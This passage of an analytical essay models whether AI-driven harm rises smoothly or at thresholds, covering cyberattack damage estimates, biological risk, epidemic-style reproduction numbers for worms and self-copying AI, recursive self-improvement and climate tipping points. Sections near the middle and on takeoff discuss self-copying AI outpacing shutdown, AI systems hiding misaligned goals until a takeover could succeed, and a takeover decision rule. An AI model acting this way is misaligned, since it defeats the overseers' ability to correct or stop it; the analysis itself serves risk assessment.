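The table gives expected values, and actual harm would follow them much more closely for the many small attackers than for the ten powerful ones. At a capability of 50, the number of small attackers past their thresholds would typically differ from 500 by about 16, which changes the harm by 16 units. At 70, the number of powerful attackers past theirs would typically differ from five by one or two, which changes the harm by about 160 units. Each powerful attacker adds 100 units at once, so the actual curve near 70 would rise in visible steps.

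### When thresholds bunch together

Thresholds bunch together when many attackers depend on the same thing. For example, if they all lack the same skill, a model that supplies it brings them all over their thresholds at about the same time. Engineers call the equivalent problem common-mode failure, in which several parts that seem independent fail together because they share a weakness.

The expected curve may not show this kind of bunching. Suppose a forecast still gives the thresholds of the thousand small attackers a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, but most of the variation now comes from a shared unknown, such as how hard a particular skill is for AI to learn. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 9.8 and the individual part has one of 2, the combined standard deviation is still 10, so the curve of expected harm is the same as before. But for any given value of the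 shared part, actual harm rises over about 5 points of capability instead of 26.

The shared weakness may also lie with the targets, as when thousands of companies run the same software. CSIS's *Who Pays?*, an analysis of the economic effects of AI-powered cyberattacks, notes that an attack can cost one company hundreds of millions of dollars, but an incident that breaches several firms and disrupts others downstream can cost an economy billions. CSIS also cites Anthropic's report that large technology companies using Mythos discovered over 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of its release. Fixing a flaw in widely used software protects many targets that would all be exposed if an attacker found it first.

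Attackers can reduce the effect of differences among targets by choosing whom to attack. In the simple model above, defences have a standard deviation of 8 points. An attacker who can pick the weakest of 100 random targets faces defences that average about 20 points below the mean, with a standard deviation of only about 3.4 points. Harm therefore starts at a lower level of capability and rises over a narrower range than it would if attackers chose targets at random.

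Profit can have a similar effect. If an attack costs $5,000 to launch and brings in $100,000 when it works, it becomes profitable on average once the chance of success passes 5%. Criminals with similar costs would reach that point at about the same time, so the number of attempts could rise sharply even if the chance of success was rising slowly.

A single release can also raise capability past many thresholds at once. If a new model raised the capability available to everyone from 55 to 75, the total in the example would jump from 691 to 1,988 units without passing through the values in between. The damage function would be unchanged. In practice, attackers take time to learn about a new tool and adapt it, which spreads the increase over time.

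A smooth average is also little reassurance when one event dominates the total. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a risk model from the research organisation GovAI, examines how AI could help people develop data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017. Suppose a thousand ordinary attacks a year cost $1 million each, and AI raises the yearly chance of a $50 billion worm from 1% to 5%. Expected annual harm rises from $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion, and the rise can be perfectly smooth. But actual losses would be $1 billion in most years and $51 billion in a few.

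### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks

The most detailed published attempt to draw such curves for AI is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. It presents nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. They range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a state using malware for espionage. The models in each of two pairs differ mainly in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets the same attackers go after bigger victims.

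Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each required step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 kinds of attacker objectives. The researchers first estimated these quantities assuming attackers got no real benefit from AI, then linked each quantity to a benchmark. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

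For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated each quantity several times, each time assuming that a different task was the hardest the AI could solve. The model has ten quantities and uses five tasks from each benchmark, so each expert had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, both before and after a group discussion. Their estimates of the number of attackers at each difficulty are in effect estimates of N · F(c), although they were not asked about individual thresholds.

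Human experts worked only on that model. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A simulation then drew thousands of combinations of estimates to produce a range for yearly damage.

The researchers compared three levels of capability: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the October 2025 AI raised the expected damage, and the AI that could solve every task raised it considerably further. None of the four main factors was consistently responsible for the increase. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, and the simulated experts cited the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure as reasons.

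In the other two models (espionage, and ransomware against large companies), the best AI of the time seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues trace part of the decline to the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges and so excluded the high values that had raised the baseline average. The decline is therefore weak evidence that AI at first makes these attacks less harmful.

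The shape of the curve depends a lot on who made the estimates. With the human experts' estimates, the damage from ransomware against small businesses rises steadily as the hardest task the AI can solve gets harder. With the simulated experts' estimates for the same attacks, the curve is jagged, and the damage sometimes falls when the AI can solve a harder task. Those drops make little sense, because an AI at the higher level can by definition still solve the easier tasks. The human experts also expected much larger increases overall, sometimes more than ten times as large.

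The human estimates may rise steadily partly because the experts saw all the tasks together. Murray and colleagues point out that this may have encouraged the experts to give a higher number for each harder task. The estimates also rose faster along BountyBench than along Cybench. This could mean that BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks, or only that the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty.

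The best hint of a threshold is in the simulated experts' written reasons. The experts often mentioned "narrow bottlenecks" and expected attacks to become much more effective once AI got past them. For attacks on large infrastructure, they thought that the AI of 2025 could not help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could. The results cover too few levels of capability to show whether damage would rise evenly between them or all at once.

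The models also omit some features that could make the total steep. They don't represent how attackers and defenders react to each other, and they assume that attackers can get around any safeguards. In a comment on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's LessWrong summary of the work, a reader objected that attacks could increase sharply once they became very profitable, and that defenders would invest more if their losses grew. SaferAI's researchers agreed, and called the models' static nature probably their biggest drawback. A sharp increase in attacks would make the curve steeper, while more investment in defense would make it flatter, so it's hard to say which way the omission biases the result.

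Experts also find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate the mean damage per attack. That damage probably has a fat tail, which means that a few extreme events account for much of the average. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme events separately and warn against basing decisions on their exact figures.

### An estimate of $67.9 billion a year

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cybercrime if anyone could use it through a public service. Low-skill attackers account for 73% of that estimate.

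The baseline is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on 27 earlier ones, crime surveys in Britain and the United States, and spending on cybersecurity. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report a crime, and the FBI's figure does not cover the whole world. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a GovAI page on the study, explains that companies and governments need such a number to decide how much additional cybercrime should count as severe, for example an increase of 10%. The $67.9 billion would be an increase of about 14%.

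Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, grouped into five tiers of attacker. For credential phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, for a total of $80 billion a year. They then assume that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of the additional attempts succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. The table combines the ten types into three groups.

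| Attackers | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill (phishing, common malware, fraud by email, ransomware against small firms) | $260 billion | $49.65 billion | 19% |
| Skilled criminals (ransomware and data theft against large firms) | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 12% |
| Elite groups and states | $90 billion | $0.25 billion | 0.3% |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 14% |

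All of these inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, which they call priors. They chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and losses so that the ten types would total $500 billion, and they say the large share of low-skill attacks is a modelling choice rather than a finding. The small share of elite attackers is also assumed. If those attackers have similar, high thresholds, as in the invented example, a calculation for one model below them would show little sign of the later rise in damage.

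The curve implied by the calculation is a straight line. The only input that changes with capability is the success rate of additional attacks by skilled criminals, which Anterola and colleagues set equal to the share of runs in which a model completes AISI's 32-step simulated attack. If p is that share, the added harm in billions of dollars is

49.9 + 30p

The estimated harm is $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the attack, $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which completes it in two runs in ten, and $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview, which completes it in six in ten. The first completed run, which the proposed threshold is meant to detect, therefore causes no jump in estimated harm. The estimate at a completion rate of zero is already almost three quarters of the estimate for Mythos Preview.

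That is weak evidence for a smooth damage function, because the straight line follows from how the calculation is set up. The calculation holds the effect on low-skill attackers constant, although that effect presumably also grew as models improved. The line is straight when plotted against the completion rate, not against capability, and the completion rate can rise steeply with skill, as the product rule shows. If p rose quickly from 0 to 0.6, it would add $18 billion just as quickly.

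Some of the modeling choices may make the estimate too low. The estimate assumes that AI raises the success rate only for the additional attempts, not for those of existing phishers. If existing phishers also succeeded 12% of the time, AI would add $35.2 billion to phishing losses instead of $19.2 billion. Anterola and colleagues also point out that fully autonomous attacks could run at machine speed, so the number of attempts would no longer depend on the number of criminals.

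Other choices may make the total too high. The researchers set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero, even though they believe defensive AI is most mature against the low-skill attacks that make up most of their total. If defenders used AI to cancel half of the added harm from those attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they cancelled all of it, to $18.25 billion. The success rate for skilled criminals is also doubtful. The simulated network gives 60%, but Anterola and colleagues also list a chance of success for each phase of such an attack, taken from SaferAI's model of ransomware against small businesses, and these multiply to only 8.4%. With the lower rate, the total would be about $52 billion.

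In this calculation, who can use a model affects the harm far more than its completion rate does. Anterola and colleagues estimate $135.8 billion of added harm if anyone can download the model, $67.9 billion with public access, $39.3 billion with safety filters, and $0.32 billion if the developer vets its customers. Moving from vetted to public access multiplies the harm by more than 200, whereas raising the completion rate from zero to 60% increases it by 36%. The estimated effect of vetting is so large because they assume it removes 99.9% of the exposure to the least skilled attackers, compared with 91% for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. These figures are again assumed rather than measured, but they illustrate how one decision about access could bring thousands of attackers over their thresholds on the same day.

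### Few attackers and no baseline in biology

Biological attacks lack the two things that make the cyber estimates possible, a large number of attackers and a record of past losses. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. They multiply the same factors as they do for cybercrime, but give no figure for the number of attempts or the harm. For biology, they depend on experts' judgments about attacks that have never happened, whereas crime surveys will eventually help to correct errors in an estimate of phishing losses.

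Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that the absence of attacks sets an upper bound on past risk, but the bound is loose. Thirty years without an attack are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance of up to about 10%.

With so few potential attackers, the total would look more like the steps of the ten powerful attackers than the smooth curve of the thousand. The potential attackers' thresholds could also be close together, because they face many of the same barriers, including practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. If AI removed one of those barriers, several groups might become capable at about the same time. But Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages of an attack can be completed by more than one route, so a barrier on one route wouldn't necessarily stop everyone. Having other routes would lower some groups'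 thresholds and could also spread the thresholds out.

The available measurements don't show how quickly capability is approaching those thresholds. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts. However, in Anthropic's trials with people writing laboratory protocols, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the rise and the later drop may both be noise.

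Even a large increase in risk might not show up in the record of past attacks. If AI raised the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 0.1% to 1%, expected harm would be ten times higher, but the chance of a decade with no attack would fall only from 99% to 90%.

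## When self-sustaining processes create a real threshold

In the calculations so far, each attack did its own damage without causing further attacks. Some events do cause more events of the same kind, as when a sick person infects others, and these chains are probably the best reason to expect a critical level. Whether a chain sustains itself depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of new events each event causes.

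### Chains that die out and chains that grow

If R is below 1, each round of events is on average smaller than the one before, and the chain dies out. One event causes R more, those cause R², and so on, so the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If R is above 1, this sum has no limit, and the chain grows until it runs out of people to infect. In the simplest model of an epidemic, everyone is susceptible at the start and people mix at random. The share z of the population that a large outbreak infects then satisfies

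z = 1 − exp(−R·z)

because exp(−R·z) is the chance that a person escapes infection by everyone who falls ill. The table applies both formulas to a population of one million.

| R | Number infected after one first case | Chance that one first case starts a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 on average | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10 on average | 0% |
| 0.99 | 100 on average | 0% |
| 1.1 | 176,000 in a large outbreak | 18% |
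| 1.5 | 583,000 in a large outbreak | 58% |
| 2 | 797,000 in a large outbreak | 80% |

The last column assumes that each person infects a random number of others, drawn independently from a Poisson distribution. The chance of a large outbreak then solves the same equation as the share infected, so the percentages match.

Even here, the curve bends sharply at an R of 1 but doesn't jump. The share infected in a large outbreak is only about 2% when R is 1.01, and it rises continuously from there. It goes from 10% to 90% as R increases from 1.05 to 2.56, a factor of 2.4. That is only slightly steeper than the fragility curves for buildings, where the same rise took a factor of about three.

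The change looks much larger when measured in people infected. When R goes from 0.9 to 1.1, the expected number infected after a single case rises from 10 to about 31,000 (an 18% chance of an outbreak that infects 176,000). People who measure harm in lives rather than as a share of the worst case can reasonably call this a threshold.

### Pathogens, worms and self-copying AI

An attack with a pathogen that doesn't spread between people harms roughly as many people as it reaches directly. If an engineered pathogen has an R (the average number of people each infected person infects) well above 1, the number of people infected at the start hardly affects the final toll. The curve of harm per successful attack against R therefore bends sharply where R passes 1.

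Expected harm can still rise smoothly with AI capability when averaged over many possible attackers and pathogens. The critical point also depends on public health. If R is 1.5, immunizing a third of the population lowers it to 1.

Computer worms follow the same arithmetic. Suppose each copy of a worm tries to infect 200 other computers before someone removes it, and 0.6% of computers have the flaw it exploits. The worm's R is 1.2, so it can spread widely. If companies fix a third of the vulnerable computers, R falls to 0.8 and the worm dies out, even though it is as capable as before.

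For an AI system that copies itself onto other computers, R is the average number of working copies that each copy sets up before someone shuts it down. If a copy sets up a new one every 20 days and survives for 10 days, R is 0.5. If it survives for 30 days, R is 1.5. R reaches the threshold of 1 when copies survive for 20 days, so crossing it depends as much on how fast defenders find the copies as on how well the system copies itself. Each copy also needs computing power, which it has to buy or steal.

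A test in which a model copies itself once is therefore weak evidence of whether R could exceed 1. This somewhat supports Anthropic's 2024 decision to turn its threshold for self-copying models into a checkpoint.

Self-copying with an R above 1 would also be a tipping point in the strict sense, because it would be hard to reverse. If R is 1.5 and defenders shut down nine out of ten copies, the rest grow back to the original number in about six rounds. To end the process, defenders have to keep R below 1, for example by finding copies twice as fast.

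### AI systems that speed up AI research

Better AI systems help researchers build still better ones. This loop could increase capability so quickly that people would have as little time to react under a smooth damage function as under a step function, even though the loop doesn't change the damage function itself.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when such a loop would accelerate even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, did not grow. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input grows by 1%.

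Higher efficiency affects the discovery of new improvements in two ways. It can make further improvements harder or easier to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, which helps with the search. Progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

When the combined effect is below 1, progress slows down unless someone keeps adding researchers or computing power. At exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to make up the difference for progress to sustain itself.

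Full automation of research does not guarantee self-sustaining improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not if each improvement makes the next one hard enough to find. The feedback loop can also pass 1, the point where it sustains itself, while people still do part of the work.

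### An estimate of the loop's strength

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product, which works like a reproduction number:

R = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5 when they measure capability with Epoch's index, so R exceeds 1 only if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%.

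The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with AI. Even if their reports are accurate, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, which gives an R of about 0.56.

By the formula 1/(1 − R), a loop of that strength would still eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would if better algorithms did not feed back into research.

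The estimate is also fragile. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. The next table shows R for each figure, assuming research inputs triple every year in all four cases.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research speed over 16 points | R |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 0.28 |
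| 3-fold | 4-fold | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2-fold | 0.59 |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 1.18 |

R is above 1 only if both of the higher figures are right, which seems unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and faster work by engineers raises total research effort by a smaller factor, since research also needs computing power for experiments. Inputs may also have grown more than threefold, which would mean a lower return to research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. But the gain per point is probably rising, so R could exceed 1 soon even if it was below 1 over the past two years.

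Passing 1 might speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would become only twice as efficient. Data could also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need new methods to learn more from the same amount of data.

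The acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) similarly disputes the common assumption that general superintelligence would follow soon after AI research is automated. Such a limit would matter a lot for harm. Hacking would probably improve along with programming, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked, but practical laboratory skill would probably lag behind.

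### What crossing 1 would look like

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar reproduction number:

R = χ·a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and release, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. More money or researchers can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress alone is not evidence that R is above 1.

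The moment when R passes 1 would not be obvious either, because just above 1 gains build up so slowly that the process can look like ordinary acceleration. The time an improvement takes to reach the next system also limits the pace. If R is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, a gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year (1.5 × 1.5), however much the developer spends.

Burtsev simulates feedback at several strengths. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence 80% of the way there. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula.

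| Feedback strength a | Highest R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Stronger feedback shortens both periods, and the dates show no unusual change in the row where R just passes 1. In that scenario, R falls back below 1 well before AGI arrives. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts.

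The combined R of a group of companies can also exceed 1 when each company's own R is below 1. Suppose that an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its competitor. Each company's own R is 0.7, but the R of the pair is 1.1. An auditor who examined each company separately could miss that the pair had crossed the threshold.

### Evidence from inside the companies

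InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, cites Anthropic's figure that in August its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only general supervision, up from 1% in March. This figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

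The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

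Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and that the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models.

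The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met when the pace of progress doubles, largely because of AI. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Zinner recounted that Anthropic declared it met in November.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. METR also warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees with access to the newest internal model estimated that it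 made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

Even a true doubling of the pace would not show that R is above 1. A loop with an R of 0.5 also eventually doubles the pace, and a single large gain, such as the first wide use of coding agents, can double it temporarily.

Before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that an intelligence explosion was not near. He relies on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. They could handle tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time, and they did no better in July than earlier in the year. By comparison, Claude Mythos Preview managed three-hour tasks at the same 80% success rate on METR's coding tests. Naam also notes that Anthropic's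 figures show no cases of AI completing research tasks fully autonomously.

This is good evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because a system that needs frequent help can still make its users much faster. METR found that most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI helping its users in this way.

Naam calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a reproduction number (R) of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up progress by 11% to 25%. METR's main estimate implies that AI speeds up progress by about 70%. The two estimates are compatible only near the bottom of METR's range, so if METR is roughly right, Naam underestimates the loop's strength.

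The argument about diminishing returns is harder to dismiss. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding.

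In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicts that by the end of 2028 an AI system will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious and describes such self-improvement as possible but not inevitable.

### A trigger based on the pace of progress

Since nobody can measure R directly, Anterola and colleagues propose to watch the pace of progress instead. Their threshold for automated research is a model that causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They calculate a company's pace as

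r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

where C is a model's score on Epoch's index and t is its release date. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times its past trend and the two releases are at least three months apart.

The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's framework, which refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework mentions only a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's rule and OpenAI's can involve the same amount of extra progress, although Anthropic's doubling sounds much less demanding. A doubled pace for a year adds one year of progress, as does a fivefold pace for three months.

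Claude Mythos Preview did not cross this line. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4. The ratio depends quite a lot on the choice of models. Measured from Opus 4.6, which came out 61 days before Mythos Preview, it is 3.29.

Fivefold progress would be easy to notice. Epoch's index has recently risen about 15 points a year, so three months at five times that pace would add almost 19 points, nearly half the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

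The trigger is a poor test of whether the loop sustains itself, because it can fire too early or too late. A loop with an R of 0.8 would eventually make progress five times as fast without ever becoming self-sustaining. A loop with an R of 1.1 and a six-month cycle could amplify a gain by at most 21% a year, so the trigger might not fire until long after R passed 1. A rule about pace makes more sense as protection against fast progress itself, which leaves less time to build safeguards whatever its cause.

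Anterola and colleagues admit that the measure is backward-looking, because developers made the progress it records before the newest model was available to help them. The formula also uses release dates, and much of the acceleration that METR found was in models Anthropic had not released. A company could avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release, so auditors would need access to internal models.

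### Gradual and abrupt takeoff

Researchers have long argued about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, because slightly weaker AI systems would change the economy before the most powerful ones arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term "recursive self-improvement", and Nate Soares think a much more abrupt change is possible, perhaps within a single project.

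Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how R would pass 1. Christiano thinks companies use every weak version of the loop as soon as it is profitable, so R rises gradually, leaving few large, easy improvements for a later system to find. Yudkowsky expects that an AI improving its own ability to do research would gain much more from each step than human researchers do. He also points to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to enormous differences in what its descendants could do.

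Yudkowsky has compared crossing this threshold to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. Each neutron led on average to only 1.0006 new ones, but the cycles were so short that the reaction doubled about every two minutes. In AI research, a cycle currently takes months because developers have to train and test each new model. An abrupt takeoff therefore requires a much stronger feedback loop or much shorter cycles.

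A gradual takeoff can still be fast. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

The two sides also disagree about whether failures of control would give warning. If capability grows gradually, weaker systems should fail first, in ways that people can survive and learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that success at controlling systems too weak to take over is little evidence about the first system that could. A system with its own goals would also have a reason to behave well until it expected a takeover to succeed.

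An AI system's decision rule can make harm discontinuous without any feedback loop. Suppose a system attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50%, and that chance rises smoothly with capability. At 49% it makes no attempt and the expected harm is zero, but at 51% it makes the attempt and the expected harm jumps to 51% of the worst case.

The jump would be less sharp if systems misjudged their chances or acted before they were ready, because some attempts would then fail early and in public. The hacking incidents involving AI agents earlier in 2026 are some evidence that systems misbehave before they can avoid getting caught. But people can only count the systems they catch, so these incidents don't rule out that a more capable system would wait.

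## What climate, ecology and radiation research found about thresholds

Climate, ecology and radiation researchers have argued for decades about whether harm has thresholds, with far better data than anyone has for AI. Climate economists disagree mainly about where to anchor a damage curve. Ecologists disagree about whether anyone could detect a threshold if it existed, and radiation researchers disagree about the effects of doses too small to study directly. All three problems also arise with AI.

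### Eight climate tipping points in one curve

The social cost of carbon is the economic damage from emitting one more tonne of CO₂. Governments can use it to set carbon prices. Economists calculate it with models that link emissions to warming and warming to losses. Most of these models left out tipping points or treated them crudely, for example by cutting world income by an arbitrary amount.

In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), Dietz, Rising and colleagues found 52 papers that modelled the economic effects of at least one tipping point, of which 21 had some basis in physical science. They then built a single model that reproduces earlier treatments of eight tipping points. Their broad definition of a tipping point doesn't require a change to be abrupt or irreversible.

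Only some of the eight involve a sudden switch. Permafrost, for instance, thaws gradually in the model as temperature rises. The West Antarctic ice sheet has some chance of starting to disintegrate in each period, and the chance grows with temperature. Even after it starts to disintegrate, the sea rises slowly.

Sudden events can produce a smooth damage function if their probability rises smoothly with temperature. Suppose a collapse would cost 5% of world income, and its yearly chance is 0.1% at 2°C of warming, 0.2% at 3°C and 0.3% at 4°C. Over a century at one of those temperatures, the chance of a collapse is about 10%, 18% or 26%. The expected loss is therefore 0.5%, 0.9% or 1.3% of income, which rises in nearly a straight line even though the actual loss is either zero or 5%.

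Dietz and colleagues ran their model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. On average, the eight tipping points raised the social cost of carbon from $52.03 to $64.80, an increase of 24.5%.

| Tipping point | Main effect in the model | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Methane release from the ocean floor | more methane in the air | +13.1% |
| Permafrost thaw | more CO₂ and methane in the air | +8.4% |
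| West Antarctic ice sheet | higher seas | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | higher seas | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | floods and droughts in India | +1.3% |
| Amazon dieback | more CO₂ in the air | +0.1% |
| Slower Atlantic currents | less warming in some countries | −1.4% |
| Loss of Arctic ice and snow | more warming at first, less later | −1.7% |

Some of these numbers are small because the models count only some of the effects, so a dramatic threshold in nature can have little effect on a damage function. In the model, the Amazon forest releases 50 billion tonnes of carbon over 50 years, equal to about five years of current emissions from fossil fuels and industry. Economists had not yet included any other harm from losing the forest, such as the loss of species. The Atlantic result also leaves out changes in rainfall and marine life.

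A few very bad outcomes pulled the average increase up to 24.5%, although three quarters of the runs had an increase below 22.5%. When Dietz and colleagues also varied their scenarios and economic assumptions, the average increase was 42.8%, and the social cost of carbon at least doubled in roughly 10% of runs.

They also estimated a damage function for the tipping points alone. Together, the eight tipping points reduce consumption per person by about 1% at 3°C and 1.4% at 6°C, so twice the warming causes only 40% more damage. They fitted a quadratic curve to the simulation results, so the curve could not show a jump even if the simulations contained one.

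### Where to anchor the curve

Keen, Lenton and colleagues call the estimate for 6°C inconceivable in a 2022 letter, *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*. The Earth was last that warm about 40 million years ago, and they argue that crossing all the tipping points would destroy critical parts of today's climate. Timothy Lenton had earlier helped introduce the idea of tipping points to climate science.

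Keen and colleagues also object to the quadratic form. Its slope changes at a constant rate, so the curve can't stay flat for a while and then suddenly steepen. They think this makes it senseless for representing tipping points and suggest a logistic curve instead.

Most of the letter concerns a different quadratic, which Dietz and colleagues had used in one of their sensitivity checks. It covers nonmarket damage, such as harm to ecosystems and health, and comes from an older economic model called MERGE. MERGE's developers assumed a loss of 2% at 2.5°C of warming and chose a quadratic because a single point is enough to determine it.

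Keen and colleagues say the 2% came from government spending on the environment in the mid-1990s, when the world had warmed by only 0.5°C. They therefore move the 2% to 0.5°C and compare three curves, where ΔT is the warming in degrees:

- The original quadratic: 0.0032·ΔT²
- The quadratic with the new anchor: 0.08·ΔT²
- The logistic: 1 / (1 + e^(2.4·(2 − ΔT)))

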